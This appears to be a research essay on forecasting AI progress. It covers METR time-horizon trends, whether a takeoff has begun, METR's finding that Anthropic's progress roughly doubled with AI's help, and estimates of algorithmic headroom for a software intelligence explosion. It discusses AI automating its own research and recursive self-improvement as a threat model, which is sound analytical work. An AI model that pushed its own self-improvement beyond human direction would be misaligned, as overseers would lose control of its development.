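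Gains can be multiplied when they apply to separate factors of one quantity. If a task takes half as much compute and each unit of compute costs half as much, the task costs a quarter as much. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency for the same reason. Gains in mathematics and coding scores shouldn't be multiplied this way, because the scores are two measurements of a model and one better training method can raise both.

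Most AI tests overlap in this way. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the common ability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The remaining 15% could reflect separate skills, so a second test adds some information, but much less than an independent measurement would.

Agreement between charts is also weaker evidence when the charts share data. FrontierMath contributes to both Epoch AI's capability index and its mathematics index, so if both bend upwards in the same year, the two bends partly reflect the same FrontierMath results.

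### From a trend to a date

The most direct use of a straight line is to estimate when something will reach a given level:

time needed = T × log<sub>2</sub>(target / current level)

Going from a 27-hour horizon to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. That is about 9 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and 18 months if they double every 7 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which would take about 2 to 3.5 years at those rates.

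Errors in the current level affect long forecasts less than errors in the doubling time. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, the forecast date is only 1.2 doublings later, or about four months. A constant 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work would add only five doublings, or 18 months. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect because it applies to every remaining doubling.

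Cotra's forecast shows how quickly such estimates can change. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November looks closer to the first guess, but it comes from harder tasks, so we can't tell from it which guess was better.

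It is much harder to say what time horizon would amount to AGI. Cotra doubts that time horizons make sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces that each take a few weeks. If such projects divide cleanly enough, AI systems that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could work together to complete projects of almost any length. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well requires a good understanding of the whole.

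Long tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what researchers do. For its November update, METR included some work that depends on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its capability index. A forecast of when AI will complete month-long software tasks is therefore fairly well supported, but a forecast of AGI also has to assume that AI's judgment will keep up.

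We can infer much less from the trend about what happens after AGI. Until then, companies keep adding chips and people along with AI labour, and the line shows the combined result. Full automation would suddenly multiply the research labour while the chips stayed the same, and past doubling times don't show how progress would respond to that. Similarly, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

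A straight line also can't show how much improvement is left. Growth towards a ceiling usually follows an S-shaped curve, and the early part of that curve looks exponential. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because tiny differences in the early points would lead to very different ceilings. On the standard S-curve, a process that can still grow a thousandfold is growing 0.1% more slowly than a true exponential, and one that can still grow a millionfold is growing 0.0001% more slowly. No existing AI benchmark is precise enough to tell the two apart.

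## Has a takeoff already begun?

No chart can show how much improvement is left, but some people think a takeoff is already under way. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is past the event horizon, meaning the point of no return. People who say this could be making any of four claims:

1. AI capability is growing exponentially, with a constant doubling time.
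2. Growth is accelerating, so doubling times are getting shorter.
3. AI is causing the acceleration by helping with AI research.
4. The acceleration would sustain itself even if companies stopped adding hardware.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. A company that hires many more researchers may speed up without any help from AI. AI could also speed up research once and then leave it at a steady, faster pace. If efficiency grew fourfold a year before and sixteenfold a year afterwards, the rate of progress in orders of magnitude would have doubled, but it would not still be rising. AI could even do much of the research without progress getting faster, if its work only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

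Altman's claim that a takeoff has begun requires AI to be accelerating AI progress and to keep doing so. Altman calls AI's help to researchers a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which requires AI to be speeding up AI research, and being past the point of no return requires that process to continue. Altman also describes AI progress as one smooth exponential curve, but this can't make 2025 the start of a takeoff, because AI capability had already been growing exponentially for years. The claim doesn't require a software intelligence explosion, which would happen on fixed hardware, because the essay also describes AI revenue paying for more data centres and robots building more robots.

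The evidence for this was thin in June 2025. Altman mentioned scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times as productive. In an experiment METR ran from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those developers were not working at frontier AI companies, but the result is a good reason to be careful with self-reported productivity.

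### Christiano's economic test

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. The world economy grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so neither event is close to having happened.

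This is only weak evidence against a takeoff in AI research, because AI could grow very quickly for years before it noticeably affected world output. Suppose AI's output starts tiny and triples every year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. When AI produces as much as everything else, world output has roughly doubled over the previous four years. One year later, AI produces three times as much as everything else, and world output has doubled again. If AI's output grows more slowly than this, takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, but if it grows faster, the one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling is complete.

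AI revenue has recently been growing more than threefold a year, but that growth could easily slow long before AI makes up half the economy. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold. Todd thinks the company can't sustain that rate because there isn't enough compute.

Todd also suggests watching the price of compute. The H100, an advanced Nvidia chip, rented for around $2 an hour. If chips could run true human-level workers and remained scarce, that price might rise towards a typical American office wage of about $50 an hour. Compute prices have usually fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. Popular new coding tools could also explain that rise, so it is at most an early sign of a takeoff.

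### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence of an acceleration comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models itself.

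METR mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, time horizons would double in about half the time they took before.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

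Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, that error accounts for part of the apparent acceleration.

METR also considered evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow or if its newer models are overfitted to the benchmarks, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

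### A single jump or a faster trend?

Before METR's assessment, much of the case for an acceleration depended on one model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only two months after Opus 4.6, but it appeared to represent about six months of ordinary progress on Anthropic's index. Todd considered four explanations: chance or catching up with competitors, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that would keep making AI better at long tasks, and AI making Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and Anthropic couldn't keep increasing model size at that rate.

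A single jump can look like a faster trend for a while. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one year an unusually large model adds another 15. Progress appears to have doubled that year, but the next year the index rises by only 15 points again.

METR's data make it hard to believe that there was only a one-time jump and no lasting increase in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. But Anthropic's newer, unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

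There may still have been a jump as well as a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, which would mean the trend is still getting steeper. However, the scores are so imprecise that there might have been no acceleration.

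### Naam's sceptical case

The technology writer Ramez Naam had a different explanation for Mythos Preview. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public index, which also includes models from OpenAI and Google, and found that Mythos Preview was roughly on the industry's trend. Todd at first treated this as a conflict between two indexes, one with more coding tasks and the other with more mathematics. A reader replied that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that Naam had only changed the scale to compare the model with other companies' models.

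Both charts could be right if Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Suppose the industry's best model goes from 150 to 165 points in a year while Anthropic's goes from 143 to 165. Anthropic has gained 22 points, almost 1.5 times the industry's 15, but progress at the frontier hasn't sped up. Catching up could also explain part of METR's result, so we should be careful about applying one company's figure to the whole industry.

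Naam argued more broadly in September 2026 that benchmarks increasingly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. This argument applies to METR's result, which covers only well-specified tasks. Suppose that time horizons on benchmarks double every 3.6 months, close to the latest estimate from Kinniment and colleagues, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work doubles every year. Horizons in real work would then double every 5.1 months, which is slower but still exponential. If the gap started to widen faster, steady progress in real work could look like an acceleration on benchmarks.

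A reasonable reply is that AI research includes many well-specified tasks. An AI that can write experimental code and make training software run faster can speed up research even if it has poor judgment about which experiments to run. Naam's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI in general is improving twice as fast than to doubt that AI could be speeding up its own development. Overall, an acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The evidence for an acceleration across the industry is much weaker.

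### Is AI the cause?

AI can't have caused every recent acceleration. Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in 2024, and Popst, a commenter on such analyses, argues that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. Popst suspects a temporary effect from companies rapidly expanding expensive new methods they had hardly used before. *METR Time Horizons* also raises the growth of reinforcement learning as a possible temporary cause. The case for AI as the cause has to depend on the acceleration after October 2025.

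METR thinks other factors probably played a large role even in late 2025. It tentatively judges that by October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled, this would mean that Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

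One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention hiring. A third, dprkay adds, prefers an explanation that Anthropic redacted but METR labels a non-AI factor.

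Another check on the claim is whether AI helps researchers enough to produce an acceleration of this size. In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Todd, writing before METR's assessment, thought this much too high and cited an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, because research also needs compute. Greenblatt expected a similar figure for 2026, between 1.15 and 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

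Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from METR's conclusion that the rate of progress has doubled to the speedup in algorithms that this implies. If compute and algorithms each used to add one order of magnitude to effective compute every year, and the total rises from two to four while compute still adds one, then algorithms must add three, so algorithmic progress has tripled. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress only needs to become 2.5 times as fast.

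Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute hasn't sped up, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now lets each of Anthropic's researchers do about ten days' work in a day.

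This figure depends heavily on how much progress has accelerated. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the lower figure that METR said wouldn't surprise it, the same calculation requires 2.6 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If progress is three times as fast, it requires 25 times as much. Cotra notes that ten is close to the result of informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Since the calculation could give anything from 2.6 to 25, the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

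Other people report much smaller gains. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI had sped up their work threefold but increased its value only 1.4-fold to twofold. They put the increase in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR thinks the change in speed probably overstates the change in value, and it sees reasons to doubt even the smaller figures.

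A controlled experiment would be better than a survey but has become difficult to run. METR began a larger experiment with developers in August 2025 and later judged its data unreliable. Becker and colleagues report that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who stayed may have been the ones AI helped least. The team also couldn't reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several AI agents working at once.

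### The redactions

METR's judgment about AI's role is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including important intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates could have shown directly how much faster Anthropic's algorithms are improving, without an inference from benchmark scores. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal.

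The assessment had other limits. Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic's earlier statements show how much the redactions can matter. The company's public risk report in August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),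 METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks that those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if automation could plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. The company has therefore not said that AI has already doubled its pace.

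### What the companies' own figures measure

AI companies have published other figures that are easy to mistake for measures of how fast AI is progressing. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by Epoch AI, where the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

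To produce the figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted the tasks into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of it.

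This measures who does the work, not how quickly models improve. Suppose a project takes 100 days and Claude now leads tasks that used to take 26 of them. If Claude finishes those tasks instantly, the project takes 74 days, which is 1.35 times as fast. The project is no faster if Claude takes as long as people did, or if staff used to do those tasks while waiting for a training run that still takes 100 days. But AI could speed up research considerably without leading any of it, by helping people do each task faster.

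The figure is more useful for estimating when AI might take over the research. Mowshowitz quotes a later extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation could be wrong if the remaining tasks are much harder to automate than the first 26%.

OpenAI's data have a similar problem. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments.

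More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since AI can write longer code than a task needs or make it easy to build things of little value. Researchers can also run more experiments without getting more good ideas. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at the company still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue. In a November follow-up, OpenAI added a capabilities index, which is closer to what we would need to measure the speed of progress.

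Some of the growth in activity may also be temporary. dprkay calculates from OpenAI's data that spending on AI by its heaviest users doubled between July 10 and August 15, 2026, to about $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of that, spending can't keep doubling every five weeks for long.

### Would the acceleration continue on fixed hardware?

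Nobody has tested this, because no leading company has stopped adding chips. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but compute was still growing throughout the period.

Cotra's model gives a rough idea of what would happen if Anthropic froze its hardware. With the equal contributions used above, effective compute used to grow by two orders of magnitude a year and now grows by four, three of them from algorithms. A freeze would immediately remove the one order that comes from larger training runs, leaving three orders a year, which is still 1.5 times the old rate. But compute for experiments would also stop growing, so algorithmic progress would slow unless AI's contribution to research labour grew fast enough to compensate.

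Cotra argues that this contribution could compound very quickly, because better models speed up the research that produces still better ones, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". The feedback loop therefore still depends on people. Whether it could sustain itself without new chips depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

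The evidence strongly supports one of the four claims, exponential growth, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Progress has likely accelerated at Anthropic, and AI is probably the main cause by now, although that conclusion relies heavily on METR's judgment of evidence that others can't see. There is no comparable evidence that the acceleration would sustain itself on fixed hardware. Altman's announcement was premature in 2025. By late 2026 one company had probably reached the kind of acceleration he described, but whether it will continue is unknown.

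## How much room for improvement will be left when AGI arrives?

A software intelligence explosion can continue only while there are better algorithms left to find, so its size depends on the algorithmic headroom (H in the earlier calculations). Nobody can measure H, because it depends on algorithms that don't exist yet. Most estimates therefore start from the human brain, which seems to learn expert work with much less computation than AI needs.

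The most detailed estimate, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, comes from an August 2025 Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden. They count the improvement left from the point when AI research is fully automated. They first work out how far the AI at that point would be from the efficiency of human learning, and then guess how far human learning is from the limits of efficiency.

### From AI to the human brain

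Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so thirty years of learning takes:

10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> operations

They then assume that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest company could manage by the end of the decade. The gap is:

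log<sub>10</sub>(10<sup>28</sup> / 10<sup>24</sup>) = 4 orders of magnitude

On these figures, the AI needs 10,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same job.

The comparison also holds only if the finished AI does as much useful research per operation as a human expert. Davidson and Houlden assume that it does, which fits their definition of full automation. A company that completes 10<sup>28</sup> operations of training in about four months has hardware that can do 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. If each AI researcher needs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, as a brain does, the company can run a million of them. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, that is equivalent to roughly 30 copies of each person, all thinking 30 times as fast.

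The brain's computation and the AI's training compute are both very uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden widen their estimate of the gap to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude.

### From the brain to the effective limits

The brain is probably not the best possible learner. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it:

| Improvement | Why the brain falls short | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
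| More data | A lifetime provides too little experience for such a large network | 10× to 100,000× |
| More relevant data | Experts spend only part of their time learning their profession | 3× to 10× |
| Better data | Even good teaching is far from ideal | 3× to 300× |
| Fewer physical constraints | Signals travel slowly, and each synapse learns only from its surroundings | 3× to 100× |
| The best of human variation | No one person has all the most useful genetic variants | 3× to 10× |
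| Better learning rules | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best design | 3× to 30× |
| Better coordination | People have to communicate through language, which is slow and imprecise | 3× to 10× |

Multiplying the lowest factors gives about 7,300, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude. Multiplying the highest gives about 90 trillion, or 14 orders. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap, so they lowered the upper estimate to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

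A few of these factors are simple to derive. An AI can study for 24 hours a day and a person for perhaps 8, which gives the factor of 3 for relevant data. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden roughly guess that doubling the computation in a lifetime's learning would add about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would take 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten. But they say the gains from better learning rules or fewer physical constraints are hard to know. They also give no reason why the upper figure for data quality should be 300 instead of 30 or 3,000.

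The largest factor is the gain from using more data, which is estimated by applying Chinchilla scaling to the brain. That rule recommends about 20 pieces of training data for each parameter of a network. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections that correspond loosely to parameters, so the rule would call for 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> pieces of data. If the brain takes in one piece a second, it gets only 10<sup>9</sup> in thirty years. By this rule, a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with much less computation. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated the saving as 4.5 orders of magnitude.

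Taken literally, this means that about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations would be enough to train the equal of a human adult, given the brain's learning algorithm and plenty of data. GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, took about 60 times as many, according to the training figure in MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The estimate for the brain is hard to believe, although nobody knows the brain's algorithm well enough to rule it out. Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may scale quite differently from language models, and the low end of their range for this factor is ten.

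Davidson and Houlden's total is a gain in ability at fixed compute. But it includes two savings in compute at fixed ability, which are the gap between AI and the brain and Besiroglu's 4.5 orders of magnitude. These savings may run out sooner than gains in ability. For example, no algorithm could train an AGI with only the compute that GPT-4 uses to produce one word. If there is more room to increase ability than to save compute, the total could be too low.

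### If AGI takes less compute to train

Kaplan's disclosure that some of Anthropic's frontier models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a good reason to repeat the first step with a smaller training run. Those models can't fully automate AI research, but suppose that the first AI to do so also takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The gap to human efficiency is then:

log<sub>10</sub>(10<sup>26</sup> / 10<sup>24</sup>) = 2 orders of magnitude

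The table keeps Davidson and Houlden's other assumptions and changes only the size of the training run.

| Training compute (operations) | Central gap to the brain | Total headroom | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 4 orders | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 3 orders | 5 to 15 | 10 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 orders | 4 to 14 | 9 |

Algorithmic progress before AGI leaves less room for improvement afterward. Suppose AGI requires a fixed amount of effective compute. If researchers make algorithms another hundred times as efficient before anyone builds AGI, the training run will need only a hundredth of the physical compute, but those two orders of magnitude of improvement will no longer be left for AGI to find.

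In the main example, 7.2 orders of magnitude of progress come before AGI and 11 come after, so 40% of progress comes before. Moving two orders of magnitude from after AGI to before it gives 9.2 before and 9 after, which raises the share to 51%. If every value of H from 4 to 14 is equally likely, this change raises the chance that most progress comes before AGI from 12% to 52%.

AGI could also take only 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train because it was easier to build than Davidson and Houlden expected. The headroom would still be two orders of magnitude smaller in their calculation, but researchers would not have made any extra progress beforehand. The share before AGI would then be 7.2 / 16.2, or 44%. A small training run is therefore evidence of less headroom, but we need to know why it was small to say how much progress came before AGI.

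The smaller run also makes the estimate more speculative. At the midpoint, the comparison with the brain accounts for 4 of the 11 orders of magnitude if the run uses 10<sup>28</sup> operations, but only 2 of 9 if it uses 10<sup>26</sup>. The rest comes from the seven guesses about improving on the brain. If AI ever learns as efficiently as people do, the brain will no longer be evidence of room for improvement.

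### Other estimates

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans. They used the same figure of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for human learning, from earlier work by Ajeya Cotra, and compared it with a hypothetical future "GPT-6" that would take 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train and be as capable as a person. They wrote this well before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the estimate is not evidence about how that model was made. By their standard, AGI would perform at least as well as the top 10% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is different from automating AI research.

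Davidson and Houlden expect the upper limit to be far beyond the brain, but don't assume that AI will reach it. If progress is equally likely to stop at any doubling before the limit, the expected gain is half the distance in orders of magnitude. For a limit five orders away, that is 2.5 orders, or about 300-fold. They mention that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect progress to stop much sooner, doubting that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Erdil and Barnett could be right even if the limit is very far away.

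Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) also starts from an assumed training run, in this case one of 10<sup>29</sup> operations. It estimates the gap to the brain at 5 orders of magnitude and adds the same 4 to 10 beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 15. The midpoint of 12 is one order higher than Davidson and Houlden's because the assumed training run is ten times as large. Forethought describes this as a rough research note and is less confident in its methods than in those of its other work.

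The note also estimates how far hardware could improve, which physics does limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. If a simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. Current chips do about 10<sup>13</sup>, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, though current chip technology could achieve only about 2 of them. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed this limit.

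Forethought thinks chip production could grow by another 5 orders of magnitude using solar power collected on Earth, and by 9 more if people captured all the Sun's energy. Algorithms would therefore provide about half of the 23 orders of magnitude available from software, chip technology and Earth-based chip production together.

We can't use Landauer's limit to check the estimate of 12 orders of magnitude for algorithms, because it limits how many operations a system can perform per joule, not how much the system can learn from each one.

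*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) discusses a mathematical limit on learning. It defines AGI as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The upper limit is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No agent can do better on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

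AIXI doesn't give a value for H, because no computer can run it. Programs that approximate it by brute force need very rapidly growing compute for each small improvement. AIXI shows how little data an ideal learner would need, whereas H depends on how much ability a real computer can get from a fixed number of operations.

Genewein and colleagues also explain why a better theory might not settle the question. Playing perfect chess would require an impossibly large search, but programs with good shortcuts play superbly with a tiny fraction of the computation. For many problems, researchers may be able to learn how good the shortcuts are only by finding and running them. If this is true of learning algorithms, researchers will have to get close to the effective limits to find out where they are.

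They think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. But they don't estimate the remaining room for improvement in orders of magnitude, and they take seriously the possibility that individual systems could get stuck. One proposed reason is that current models learn mainly from concepts people have already worked out. A model trained only on texts from before Newton might never arrive at general relativity, however efficiently it learned from them. New concepts might require physical experiments, which better algorithms can't speed up much.

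A forecast of rapid progress also implies a minimum amount of room for improvement. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that a company going as fast as it can would gain about 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after full automation. Hardware growth might provide part of that, but most would have to come from algorithms. This is a guess about speed, so it isn't independent evidence that the improvements exist.

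These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. Both Forethought papers use the same guess of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond the brain, and both, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, use 10<sup>24</sup> operations for human learning. An error in either the guess or the figure would make all three estimates wrong.

### How good is the comparison with people?

The brain doesn't do arithmetic the way a chip does, so nobody can count its operations directly. If it did the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, thirty years of learning would take 10<sup>26</sup>. An AI trained with 10<sup>28</sup> operations would be only two orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, and one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> would match it. If the brain did only 10<sup>13</sup> a second, the gaps would be six and four orders. A hundredfold error in either direction from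 a brain estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> a second therefore covers Davidson and Houlden's whole range of 2 to 6 orders for the first AI, before allowing for uncertainty about the AI itself.

The amount of compute AGI will need is just as hard to estimate. Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast also used the brain, but its median requirement for human-level AI was 10<sup>35</sup> operations, which would make the gap eleven orders of magnitude instead of four under the same formula. According to *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), that forecast had a median date of 2050, and Davidson's later model used the same method to set AGI's compute requirement and predicted 2040. If AGI arrives within the next few years, the brain will have been a poor guide to how much compute AGI needed.

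Cotra also directly estimated how much less efficient computers would be than brains, centring on a factor of 1,000. One reason was that many AI models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* objects that this is a fact about existing algorithms. An AI that used the brain's own learning algorithm might need no more data than a person, but someone would first have to work out what that algorithm is.

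Evolution also makes it harder to compare how efficiently people and AI learn. Hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have shaped the human brain, so a baby doesn't start as a blank network. If we count all of that as training, people may be much less efficient learners than AI.

I don't think we should count it all.

The human genome can hold at most about 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses in the brain, so evolution can't have stored much detailed knowledge in the brain's connections. Its role was more like designing the learning algorithm than training the network. AI companies also begin each training run with algorithms that took researchers decades to develop, and nobody counts that work as training compute. Still, evolution may have given the brain useful assumptions about objects, space and other people that AI researchers would find hard to reproduce.

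Data efficiency is also easy to confuse with computational efficiency. *The sample efficiency black hole* gives the example of a teenager learning to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting sixteen years of earlier physical experience, the teenager has used at least 3 to 4 orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. But a brain does a lot of computation for each second of experience, and larger networks generally learn more from each example, so some of the brain's advantage may come from its size.

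This matters for the largest factor in Davidson and Houlden's table. The brain is a huge network that gets little data, which may be why it learns so much from each experience and why it looks inefficient by the Chinchilla rule. A smaller network with more data would save computation but give up some of the brain's ability to learn from few examples. An AI may not be able to have both advantages in full.

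People also learn under better conditions than language models do. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people can look for information they lack and get feedback on what they do, while a language model in pre-training mostly reads what others have written. Giving AI similar conditions would count as algorithmic progress in the broad sense. But it would close part of the gap to the brain by providing more relevant and better data, and data relevance and quality are also listed among the improvements *beyond* the brain, so the two steps may count some gains twice.

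### Overlapping gains and missing precedents

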